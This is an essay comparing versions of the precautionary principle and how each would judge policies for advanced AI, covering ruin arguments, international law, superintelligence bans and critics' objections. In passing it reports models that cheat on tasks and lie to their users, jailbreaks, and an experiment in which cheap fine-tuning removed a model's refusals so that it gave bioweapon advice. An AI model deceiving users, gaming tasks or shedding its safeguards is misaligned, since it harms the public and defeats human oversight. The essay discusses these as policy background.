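# Strong and weak precautionary principles and their conflicting verdicts on AI

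## What a precautionary principle says, and how its versions differ

A precautionary principle is a rule for deciding what to do about an activity that may cause serious harm when the science of that harm is unsettled. The everyday version is "better safe than sorry". Governments first wrote such rules for air pollution and for toxic waste at sea. Campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have since applied them to genetically modified crops, human cloning and artificial intelligence (AI).

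AI looks like an obvious candidate for precaution. Some researchers fear a loss of control, where AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct them, and there is no agreed estimate of how likely that is. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) see no scientific consensus on the probability that AI will cause human extinction, only general agreement that it is above zero. They use the precautionary principle to argue that international law still obliges states to act on the threat.

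Bourguignon (2015), in *The precautionary principle*, a survey for the European Parliament's research service, reports that no definition of the principle is universally accepted. Some versions do little more than rule out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delaying protective measures. Others would prohibit an activity until someone proves it harmless. Two people who favour "the precautionary approach" to AI may therefore want quite different policies.

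### Origins

West German officials gave the precautionary principle its legal form in the 1970s, while preparing legislation on air pollution. They called it the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which can also mean "foresight principle". Aronson's *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle* traces the clean-air laws back to the 1960s and the first English-language documents to 1982. The principle responded to a series of cases in which regulators had waited too long for proof of harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that officials disregarded the chance that asbestos caused lung disease because the link was unproven, and that by the time it was proven, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Bourguignon also lists leaded petrol, which stayed in use from the 1920s to the 1990s. Researchers have since associated children's exposure to lead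 with brain damage.

An early international commitment came from the *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1987), held in London in November. Ministers from eight countries and a member of the European Commission accepted that protecting the sea might require them to control the most dangerous substances before anyone had established a causal link "by absolutely clear scientific evidence". They also set a target of roughly halving, between 1985 and 1995, the persistent toxic substances that rivers and estuaries carried into the sea.

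### The weak, strong and super-strong texts

The most quoted wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It provides that states should apply a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". If serious or irreversible damage threatens, they may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This is the weak precautionary principle. It applies only to grave harm, covers only measures worth their cost, and lets poor states do less than rich ones.

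The Rio sentence is even weaker on a close reading, because by itself it requires nothing. The philosophers Turner and Hartzell (2004) repeat this earlier point in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. A government that ignores a threat still complies as long as it does not give scientific uncertainty as its reason. It could cite cost or more urgent business instead. This is a problem for anyone who wants to derive a duty to regulate AI from such a text. Druzin and colleagues combine the Rio sentence with the right to life in human rights law, and they argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law that extends well beyond the environment. Bourguignon describes that legal status as still in dispute.

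The strong precautionary principle comes from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and environmental activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis treated new products as safe until victims proved the damage. Their statement, which the convener published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent rather than the public. It also calls for an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including no action. The signatories wanted precaution in "all human endeavors",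 which includes AI, whereas Principle 15 concerns the environment.

The super-strong precautionary principle comes from testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Brent Blackwelder, president of the campaign group Friends of the Earth. He was asking for a ban on cloning human babies and a moratorium on cloning embryos for research. In *Cloning* (2002), Blackwelder argued that when an activity carries a risk of significant damage and scientists cannot settle the nature or likelihood of that damage, decision-makers should prevent the activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". He cited past disasters such as the blight that destroyed America's chestnut trees and the industrial chemicals still in the Hudson River. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-541* includes both his speech and his written statement, but the quoted sentence appears only in the written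 statement. In the speech, he gave milder advice of the "look before you leap" kind.

| | Weak | Strong | Super-strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of precaution | Measures must be cost-effective | No mention | No mention |
| How grave the harm must be | Serious or irreversible | Any threat of harm | Significant |
| Who bears the burden of proof | No mention | The proponent of the activity | In effect, the proponent |
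| Standard of proof | None given | None given | Evidence that the damage will not occur |
| What follows | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay | Take precautionary measures | Prevent the activity |

Versions that are stricter in one respect can be looser in another. The strong text sets the lowest threshold for the gravity of harm, since any threat is enough, while Blackwelder's super-strong version requires significant damage. The super-strong version is stricter in its standard of proof, because it demands certainty that the harm *will not* occur. Even criminal courts convict on less than certainty, and few empirical sciences could ever provide it.

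The strong text does not specify its standard, and its sponsors had a looser one in mind. A fact sheet in a newsletter by Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues (1998), *The Precautionary Principle*, would require proponents to show that a technology is "safe or necessary" and that no better alternative exists. A developer who could not prove safety might therefore still be allowed to proceed by proving need. The fact sheet also calls for substantial evidence of some kind before precautions are taken, and suggests that slowing down to learn more is sometimes best.

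According to Bourguignon, most experts agree that the principle does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof, as its stronger versions do. But governments, and not only campaigners, have supported something close to the super-strong standard for one activity. At the North Sea Conference, ministers agreed that from January 1989 nobody should dump material in the North Sea unless there was no practical alternative on land and someone could show that the material posed no risk to the marine environment. In the same document, they asked for much less in the case of pollution from rivers. How strict a version people will accept seems to depend a good deal on what they would have to give up.

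### Taking a version apart

The philosopher Neil Manson worked out a way to read any of these texts, in a 2002 paper on which Turner and Hartzell build. Every version, on his analysis, has the same parts. A *damage condition* specifies the harmful effect that the activity might have. A *knowledge condition* specifies how much anyone must know about the causal link between the activity and the effect. A *remedy* specifies what to do once both conditions hold. The general form is then:

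If activity A might cause damage of kind D, and the evidence that A causes it reaches level K, then do R.

Anyone can generate a new precautionary principle by changing D, K or R. In the Rio text D is serious or irreversible damage, K is some threat short of full certainty, and R is a ban on one kind of excuse. In Blackwelder's, D is significant damage, K is a risk whose nature or likelihood science has not settled, and R is prohibition. (Manson himself used the scheme to attack versions that act on the bare possibility of catastrophe, since a precaution might bring on a catastrophe too.)

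Turner and Hartzell applied this scheme to the Wingspread text and found all three parts vague. The knowledge condition causes the most trouble. If the slightest indication of possible harm counts as a "threat", every risky activity qualifies, but if a threat needs solid preliminary evidence, the principle stops working in exactly the cases of scientific uncertainty it was written for. This difficulty applies directly to fears about AI, because much of the concern is about systems that nobody has built yet.

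The remedy is also unclear, because "precautionary measures" can mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the amount of harm while the activity goes on, or arranging in advance to repair the damage. For AI, those might be, respectively, a prohibition on building certain systems, safety tests before release, limits on what a released system can access, and a compensation fund. A compensation fund is a sensible remedy for harm from a faulty medical chatbot but could not remedy extinction, so the damage condition someone has in mind already narrows the remedies worth discussing.

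### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

Decision theorists speak of risk when the possible outcomes are known and each has a probability, as with dice or car insurance. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is a situation in which the possible outcomes are known but no probabilities can be assigned to them. (Where even the list of outcomes is incomplete, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy speaks of ignorance.)

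None of the three texts distinguishes hazards whose probability is known from those whose probability nobody can estimate. "Lack of full scientific certainty" describes both, even a hazard with a well-measured 5 percent chance. The distinction matters because the usual method of choice, weighting each outcome by its probability and adding up, requires probabilities. Rules that don't need them include maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest.

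### A decision table for AI

The versions are easier to compare on a single decision. Suppose that governments acting together must choose one of three policies for advanced AI. Under *Race*, developers face no special rules. Under *Pace*, they go more slowly and have safety duties. Under *Ban*, nobody builds the technology. The governments must choose without knowing whether AI is safe, dangerous unless paced, or dangerous however it is built, and the result depends on which of these is true.

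| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous unless paced | AI is dangerous however it is built |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| **Pace** | 80 | 80 | −1,000 |
| **Ban** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative rather than measured. They fix only an order and rough proportions, so that later sections can apply other rules to the same case. Zero stands for a world without advanced AI, 100 for its full benefits and −1,000 for a catastrophe. Pace loses 20 of the 100 to delay and the expense of safety work. The values for Ban rest on the generous assumption that the ban holds everywhere. Pace does better than Race only in the middle column. In the right-hand column, the safety duties achieve nothing and Pace ends as badly as Race.

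People often leave the middle row out of public debate. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* warns against treating precaution as a choice between banning and allowing, and urges regulators to ask how and under which conditions a technology should be used. It imagines a regulator deciding whether to approve the first steam engine with knowledge of modern climate science. That regulator could well have refused, and humanity would have lost the industrial growth that lifted it out of general scarcity. The OECD would have had the regulator permit the engine with periodic reviews, or begin with small trials. That approach works for a harm that builds up over two centuries. Whether it works for AI depends on whether the danger would become apparent in time for a review to catch it, which is roughly the difference between the middle column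 and the right-hand one.

Read literally, the super-strong text requires Ban, because Race and Pace each have a −1,000 in their rows and no available evidence shows that the damage will not occur. The benefits are irrelevant, so the answer would still be Ban if the 100 were 100,000. Only evidence could change it. Proof that the right-hand column is false would permit Pace but not Race, which would need proof that AI is safe even without special rules. If researchers could get such proof only by building the systems in question, the ban would prevent them from getting the evidence needed to lift it.

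The strong text rules out Race, at least until developers have met their burden of proof, because AI raises a threat of harm and Race includes no precautionary measure. It does not decide between Pace and Ban, because both are precautionary measures and the Wingspread signatories did not say how much precaution is enough.

Read literally, the weak text does not determine which row to choose. It removes one argument for Race, that the rules can wait because nobody has yet shown AI to be dangerous. Justifying Pace also requires finding that pacing is cost-effective. That is not hard on these numbers, since Pace yields 20 less than Race if AI is safe and 1,080 more if AI is dangerous unless paced. Pace is therefore the natural choice for a reader of Principle 15. Ban is harder to justify, because it yields 80 less than Pace in each of the first two columns and does better only in the third,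 where it avoids the loss of 1,000. But a government that considered the third column probable enough could call Ban cost-effective too, and cite the same sentence from Rio. That judgment depends on the probability of each column, which Principle 15 does not specify.

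## The case for strong precaution against AI catastrophe

Taken literally, Wingspread's strong text rules out Race and then leaves governments to choose between Pace and Ban. People who fear an AI catastrophe usually want more from precaution than that, and they give reasons that the Wingspread signatories did not. Different writers stress different parts of the argument, but put together it has four steps:

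1. The harm may be total and irreversible. AI systems that escaped human control could kill everyone, or take away people's power over their own future for good.
2. Nobody can learn from a first failure. Engineers normally study an accident and fix the next model. After this accident there may be no engineers, or none who can still change anything.
3. Those who gain are not those who bear the risk. Developers and investors would collect much of the profit, while the danger extends to everyone alive.
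4. So the burden of proof falls on the developer. Whoever wants to build the system must show that it is safe, and the public does not have to show that it is dangerous.

An example of the first step comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to postpone superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task), possibly for decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) list economic collapse, war, engineered pandemics and police states among the things advanced AI might cause. They think humanity could probably survive all of these, but they put AI systems capable of permanently disempowering humanity in a different class because nobody could undo the result.

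On the second step, Druzin and colleagues contrast AI with climate change, which moves slowly enough to allow some trial and error. With AI there may be only one chance, since people who have lost control of a system cannot correct it. They quote the warning "The proof, we fear, will kill us," which Vanuatu's ambassador gave climate negotiators in 1991 when others wanted to wait for conclusive evidence.

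This second step is more open to dispute than it looks. Small failures usually come before large ones, and Scher and colleagues themselves draw lessons from small ones: users still trick models into producing forbidden outputs, and models cheat on tasks and lie to their users. They reply that much harder problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. The step therefore depends on the technical claim that experience with weaker systems is a poor guide to stronger ones. Someone who rejects that claim can accept the rest of the argument and still prefer to proceed by careful trials.

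Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) give a legal version of the third step in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They warn that without guardrails the benefits of AI may never arrive, or may go to a select few while the rest of society carries the risks. Extinction is a slightly odd case because a developer whose AI kills everyone dies too, whereas the owner of a factory that poisons a river can live upstream. The gains and the say in the decision are still unequally shared. Fear for their own lives may not restrain developers much, because each expects the others to go ahead. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

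Catastrophe takes priority over everyday harm because it is irreversible and leaves no second try. A hiring program that discriminates against women does real damage, but its makers can fix the program and a court can compensate the applicants. The unequal split of gains and risks applies to the hiring program as much as to superintelligence, so it supports putting the burden of proof on developers in general but not worrying about extinction first.

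### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and four co-authors tried to give the first two steps a mathematical basis. They distinguished ordinary harm from *ruin*, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler can win back half his money, but if he loses all of it he can't bet again, even at good odds.

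One argument for strong precaution is that a small risk of ruin can become large when it is repeated. If an activity carries a chance *p* of ruin each year, and the years are independent, the chance of ruin within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 percent a year, the chance of ruin within 100 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

| Chance of ruin each year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
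|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Someone who accepts a risk of ruin because it is small has the same reason to accept each small risk that follows. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

That conclusion requires the yearly risk to persist. If it started at 1 percent and halved every year, the chance of ruin over all future time would be just under 2 percent. The calculation with a persistent risk fits a world in which companies keep releasing more powerful systems and never get better at making them safe. It adds little if, as Druzin and colleagues describe it, the danger lies in a single event, the first loss of control over a superintelligence. Arguments about AI often use the images of "one shot" and of a gambler who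 plays too long, but these describe different dangers.

The other part of the argument is about the size of the harm. Taleb and colleagues measure harm by both the amount of destruction and how long it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they count it as an infinite loss, and any chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit. In the decision table, this amounts to replacing each −1,000 with minus infinity. The probability-weighted total for Race is then minus infinity unless governments are certain that AI is safe. Pace has the same total if there is any chance that AI is dangerous no matter how it is built. Ban still has a total of zero, which makes it the best option.

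This is a much stronger result than anyone can get from the Wingspread text, but it is fragile. If a ban left any chance of ruin, say through a secret project, its total would also be minus infinity, and we could no longer rank the three policies by their totals. An infinite loss is also hard to defend, because humanity will not last forever. Its early end would be an enormous but finite loss, and with a finite loss the probabilities matter again. Critics make the related complaint that such reasoning repeats Pascal's wager. The point about repetition does not depend on infinite losses, so these objections do not apply to it.

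Taleb and colleagues reserve precaution for harm that can spread through a whole system, and leave local harm to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They class small-scale nuclear power as a local risk because even a bad accident has a limited reach. They class genetically modified crops as a systemic risk because the plants can cross with wild relatives, and nobody could then remove them. They use the same distinction to answer the objection that precaution would stop anyone from crossing the road, since a pedestrian's fatal mistake does not spread to other people.

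Within this restricted domain, they require proposers to establish safety with "scientific near-certainty", a standard only a little short of Blackwelder's super-strong demand. They also argue that doubts about the science are no reason to relax. The less we trust a model of the risk, the wider the range of outcomes we should expect, and a wider range includes more disasters.

Their two test cases were crops and reactors, but we can also ask whether harm from AI could spread. Software is very easy to copy. Arbel and colleagues note that Llama 2, a leading model that Meta released in 2023, is a file of about 140 gigabytes, small enough to fit on many phones. Spread alone would not cause ruin, though, since a million copies of a harmless chatbot are still harmless. The argument applies to AI only if some system could do irreparable damage, which probability theory cannot establish.

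### The threshold that Wingspread lacks

The Wingspread version of the strong principle, however, applies to any threat of harm, so it covers a chatbot that gives bad dietary advice as well as a superintelligence. Anyone who cites the principle as a reason to deal with catastrophe first is relying on a ranking of harms that the text does not contain.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a version that includes the missing threshold. His catastrophic harm precautionary principle, which he called the Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), reserves special precaution for the worst outcomes. Sunstein is better known as a critic of precaution, and opponents of AI regulation cite him as one, but Druzin and colleagues point out that he makes an exception for potential catastrophes under Knightian uncertainty. In those cases, he writes, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal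 of sense", and regulators may act on less evidence than usual.

Sunstein's version fills the gap, but with concessions that some advocates of strong precaution would not want to make. He still expects regulators to choose the least costly means to their end, and he lowers the evidence they need, which is a milder step than making developers prove safety. In the decision table, his principle counts against Race. It then favours Pace if pacing gives enough safety margin, and Ban if only a ban does.

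Sunstein's threshold is also lower than the ruin argument's. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would surely be a catastrophe in his sense, but the survivors could rebuild, so the claim that ruin is permanent would not apply. Advocates who use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably blur this difference, and it affects which AI systems they would restrict.

### A legal duty to regulate

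Druzin and colleagues claim that precaution is now a general principle of international law, and they cite its wide adoption as evidence. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology adopt it, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety lets members act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient. A European Union court has extended the principle from the environment to health and consumer safety.

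One argument joins precaution to the right to life, which binds every state as customary law. The familiar part of that right, the ban on arbitrary killing, applies only to state agents, so it does not cover the private companies that build advanced AI. The argument therefore relies on states' less familiar duty to protect people against threats to life from any source, whether a company, a flood or a machine. In 2019 the Human Rights Committee, the United Nations body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, extended this duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats", even where nobody has yet died. In a later case against Australia, it considered deaths that rising seas might cause in 10 to 15 years. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes.

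If states must guard against grave threats to life, and precaution means that lack of certainty is no excuse for waiting, then they must assess the risk of extinction from AI and pass laws on the licensing, operation and supervision of AI work. A state can also be responsible for harm that its activities cause abroad, so it could not defend itself by saying that the victims lived elsewhere. Part of the reason for taking the human rights route is that courts and committees that can hear such complaints already exist.

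Nearly every step in this argument can be challenged, and the paper itself cites most of the opposing authorities. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst limits the principle to the environment. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution explicitly, but in a passage on climate change and environmental damage. In cases about protecting particular people from violence, the European Court has required a "real and immediate" risk, which is hard to show for a system that nobody has built. On a weaker reading, precaution only permits states to regulate and gives them a defence when trading partners complain.

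The reversed burden of proof has the least legal support. Druzin and colleagues think it logical to place the burden on AI developers, who know most about their own products. But they concede that this reading of precaution does not yet have enough international backing, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay. Human rights law also does not bind companies directly. The legal argument therefore supports doing something more convincingly than it supports the fourth step. It excludes Race, but Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others.

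### Regulating the technology or its uses

Arbel and colleagues argue for regulating AI as a technology, with oversight starting during research and development, before anyone knows what a model will be used for. Most legal writing on AI deals instead with applications, such as who pays when a driverless car hits a pedestrian.

Advocates of strong precaution give mostly technical reasons. A modern model's abilities emerge in training rather than being programmed one by one, and they sometimes surprise its developers, as when ChatGPT, a language model, turned out to play chess well. Nobody can interpret a model's inner workings with much confidence. Models also increasingly act on their own, through the internet and physical equipment.

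They open with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that shows the problem with late controls. Researchers asked a Meta model how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, and the model refused. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million on training it. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that stripped out the safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice on recreating the virus. A rule that covered only the use of the finished product would have come too late, because the model was already in the hands of anyone who wanted to alter it. (Arbel and colleagues add that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a bioweapon.)

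Arbel and colleagues propose precaution but not a ban, giving AI's potential benefits equal consideration and denying that their argument is luddite. They want prior oversight, lawsuits, international agreements and investment in safety research, which aligns them with Pace. The risks they list range from bias, fraud and loss of privacy to extinction. They don't put catastrophe first, and they think regulating the technology itself would help with all of these risks. One can therefore accept strong precaution for AI because the technology is opaque and hard to recall, without settling how likely the worst case is.

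### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for a reversed burden of proof is a single sentence. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute had counted about 134,000 signatures. Each clause does a separate job:

- "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The starting position is that nobody may build it. The clause covers development, so a company could not train such a system and merely keep it off the market.
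- "not lifted before there is". The prohibition has no end date, unlike the six-month pause that the institute's open letter had proposed in 2023. Those who want to build must bring about the conditions for lifting it, and their opponents have nothing to prove.
- "broad scientific consensus". The judges are scientists in general, and a developer's own assurance is not enough. "Broad" leaves room for some dissenters.
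- "that it will be done safely and controllably". This is what the scientists must agree on. They have to expect that the actual project will be safe, which is more than believing that a safe method exists.
- "strong public buy-in". This condition has nothing to do with evidence. It responds to the complaint that a few companies are taking a risk on everyone's behalf.

One signatory gives that complaint as the reason for signing. The essay *the perpetual technological cage* argues that without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but not the gains.

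The Statement requires less proof of safety than Blackwelder's super-strong text, which allows no remaining risk, because scientists can agree that something is safe while knowing that it sometimes fails, as they do about passenger aircraft. How much less depends on what "safely" means, and two prominent signatories seem to differ on that. In the institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio looks for systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is close to Blackwelder's standard. Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only requires adequate safety measures.

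The Statement is also stricter than the super-strong text because it would let the public refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, whereas Blackwelder would have allowed an activity once science had cleared it. A US poll that the institute released with the Statement suggests that the public would refuse at present. In that poll, 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the existing, unregulated course.

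The ban the signatories want is narrower than Ban in the decision table, since it covers only systems that surpass people across the board. Several of them say that specialised tools can deliver the benefits in medicine and energy. If they are right, their version of Ban keeps a good part of the 100 and is a much better option than the table suggests. If the largest benefits come only from superintelligence, zero is more accurate. The ban's boundary is also uncertain. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. The Statement's preamble, reprinted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, sets the threshold at *essentially all* such tasks, which developers would reach later.

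The sentence leaves open who would enforce the prohibition or certify the consensus. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement to show what enforcement might involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would monitor training runs above 10²². Many existing models are near or above the upper limit. Groups of more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities, and the coalition would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan gives up useful AI, could help authoritarian governments and would hurt financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and they point out that the nuclear industry takes strict measures against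 far smaller risks.

### Later statements

The declarations about AI that several groups issued in 2026 differ in how much of the four-step argument they adopt. The earlier *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) adopted only the beginning. Its signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not say who bears the burden of proof.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, goes furthest. It repeats the 2025 Statement's prohibition on superintelligence with both conditions, but slightly changes the wording of one. In the version on *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign page from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, scientists must agree that the work "can be done safely and controllably", where the Statement has "will be". Read literally, the new wording is easier to satisfy, since a safe method could exist that a hurried company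 might not use. The Declaration also extends the reversed burden to less capable systems. Highly autonomous AI would need independent review before development wherever its controllability "is not obvious", so doubt alone would trigger the review.

Popular YouTube creators lead a campaign with a simpler demand. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2026) calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, and sets no test that a developer could pass or fail. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (9 November 2026) is even further from the strong principle. Its signatories start from a shared interest in building advanced AI that is safe, useful and widely available, so they assume that someone will build it.

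A week later, on 16 November, the European Group on Ethics and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which both advise the European Commission, published a joint statement. The Commission described this as an unusual step, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). In Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (2026), the two bodies use the language of strong precaution, calling safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI, but they recommend graded controls. Lower-risk uses may move faster, while uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing and human oversight. They propose no general prohibition, so their position is a form of Pace in which irreversibility helps set the speed.

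The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them. Any reversed burden of proof needs something like this, because a developer who must prove safety has a strong incentive to produce favourable evidence. The advisers' other main proposal is to collect incident reports and learn from "failures and near misses", which is how aviation became safe. This fits the strong case less well, because people can learn from a failure only if they survive it.

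## The case that precaution condemns regulation as much as it condemns AI

The case for strong precaution looks at what could go wrong if developers go ahead with AI. Its critics look at what could go wrong if governments stop them, and they conclude that any principle strict enough to forbid AI would forbid regulating it too. The argument has four steps:

1. Strong precaution forbids whatever might cause grave harm, even if the evidence for that harm is speculative.
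2. Leaving AI unregulated might cause grave harm.
3. Regulating AI might also cause grave harm, for instance by delaying a vaccine.
4. So strong precaution forbids both regulating AI and leaving it unregulated.

The argument also applies to compromises, because a mild regulation can let a dangerous system through or delay a useful one. A principle that forbids every option gives no guidance on which to choose. This objection is more serious than the familiar one that precaution is expensive. Even people who would spend any amount on safety have to answer it, because the harm to be avoided in step 3 is also a matter of safety.

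### From Pascal's wager to AI

In the 2002 paper that set out the three parts of a precautionary principle, Neil Manson also attacked a version he called the catastrophe principle. It requires a remedy whenever an activity might possibly lead to catastrophe, however thin the evidence. Manson compared this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God the only sensible bet. A standard objection is that there might instead be a god who punishes those believers. If bare possibility is enough, that god counts as much as Pascal's, and the wager gives no reason to believe. The catastrophe principle has the same weakness, because a remedy might also lead to catastrophe. A ban on AI might prevent AI from destroying humanity but leave humanity defenceless against something else.

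A student essay on this argument, *Final paper for PHIL321*, quotes Manson's conclusion that a possible catastrophe cannot compel us to adopt a remedy unless we know that the remedy is not catastrophic. Nobody ever knows that a remedy will not be catastrophic, so on a literal reading Manson's condition blocks every remedy. It also applies the super-strong demand for proof to remedies instead.

Cass Sunstein gave the argument its best-known form. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he rejects strong precaution because "it leads in no direction at all", and he repeats the charge of paralysis in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He takes the strong principle to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He adds that the risk must meet a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility, but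 he thinks plausible risks lie on every side of most decisions, so his argument does not need Manson's bare possibilities.

Sunstein argues that people feel guided by the principle, even though it gives no advice, because they see only some of the risks. They dislike losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, so a new danger troubles them more than the absence of a new cure. They tend to see nature as benign and technology as dangerous. They fear what they can easily picture, and overlook probabilities and the side effects of regulation. Governments are selective too. Europe was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, but the United States was more cautious about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood, so a general commitment to precaution cannot explain the difference between them.

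The same psychology may well affect opinion on AI, since a rogue machine is easier to imagine than a patient who died because a drug was delayed. This explains how someone might fear AI without good reason, but it doesn't show that fear of AI is mistaken.

Clarke (2005), in *Future Technologies, Dystopic Futures and the Precautionary Principle*, applies the argument to AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. He argues that versions of the principle strong enough to support significant restrictions on these technologies give contradictory recommendations, while weaker versions avoid the contradiction but do not support the restrictions. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the general form of this argument the dilemma objection. The objection is that strong versions of the principle are incoherent, while weak versions are trivial because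 no reasonable person insists on certainty before taking precautions.

The charge that the weak version is trivial is exaggerated, since some people reject it. Sunstein calls it a truism, but he also cites a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step on global warming until "we are sure" that it is a problem.

### What regulation might cost

The self-defeat argument works only if the harms of regulation are grave enough to trigger a precautionary principle, and many of the harms that critics list are not. In a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin gave an early list of ten ways precaution undermines AI. Most of them, such as slower development, higher prices and fewer choices for consumers, are ordinary economic costs. The clearest exception is the last, that countries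 competing with China for influence would lose competitiveness and national security.

Delays to medicine are more serious. In early 2025, Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, applied Sunstein's charge to AI, citing vaccine development and the modelling of protein folding as examples of what society could lose if regulators held AI back. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI is certain to bring substantial benefits, while there is no consensus that it threatens human existence. He would postpone regulation aimed at that threat until regulators know more. The Rio text rules out using uncertainty to justify such a delay, unless McGinnis can show that no such regulation would be cost-effective.

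US officials share the worry about rivals. An executive order of January 2025 revoked earlier AI policies as barriers to innovation so that the United States could keep its global lead, and Druzin and colleagues cite it as an example of this view. Congressman Jay Obernolte, whom Ethics Unwrapped mentions, appeals more generally to freedom and entrepreneurship. The fear of losing a lead is a good objection to rules that one country adopts alone, but a much weaker one to rules that all the leading countries adopt together, which is the choice in the decision table.

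Enforcing joint rules brings a different danger. The price of computing has roughly halved every two to three years since 1945. If restrictions on chips raised it tenfold, progress at that rate would cancel the increase in seven to ten years, and many more people could then afford a forbidden training run. Opponents of an indefinite pause conclude that maintaining one would require governments to watch computers and researchers everywhere, and perhaps to go to war with countries that refused to join. They also fear that the surveillance would continue after the pause ended.

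Other critics think regulation would protect the companies that already lead. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that precaution can distort regulators' priorities and justify protectionism. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), a chartered engineer who blogs under the pseudonym prof serious similarly argues that existing industries are visible and organised, while the people who would benefit from an undeveloped technology are hard to identify and cannot lobby. The engineer also thinks regulation in general shares a weakness of the super-strong ban, because it prevents the experiments that might justify lifting the rules.

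Both critics would still let governments act. The engineer wants an observatory that can see data on how people use AI and reports of incidents and near misses, and that reports directly to bodies able to restrict a system quickly, if necessary before anyone is harmed. AEI prefers rules for particular applications to general ones. In a second AEI report, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that safety rules cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee. Howell wants society to rely more on redress and insurance, but insurance, like a compensation fund, cannot remedy extinction.

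Most of these are objections to costly or badly designed regulation. They support weighing costs carefully, but they don't show that a strong precautionary principle contradicts itself. Only a few of the harms, such as a war over enforcement or a lasting police state, are as large as those strong precaution is meant to prevent.

### The innovation principle

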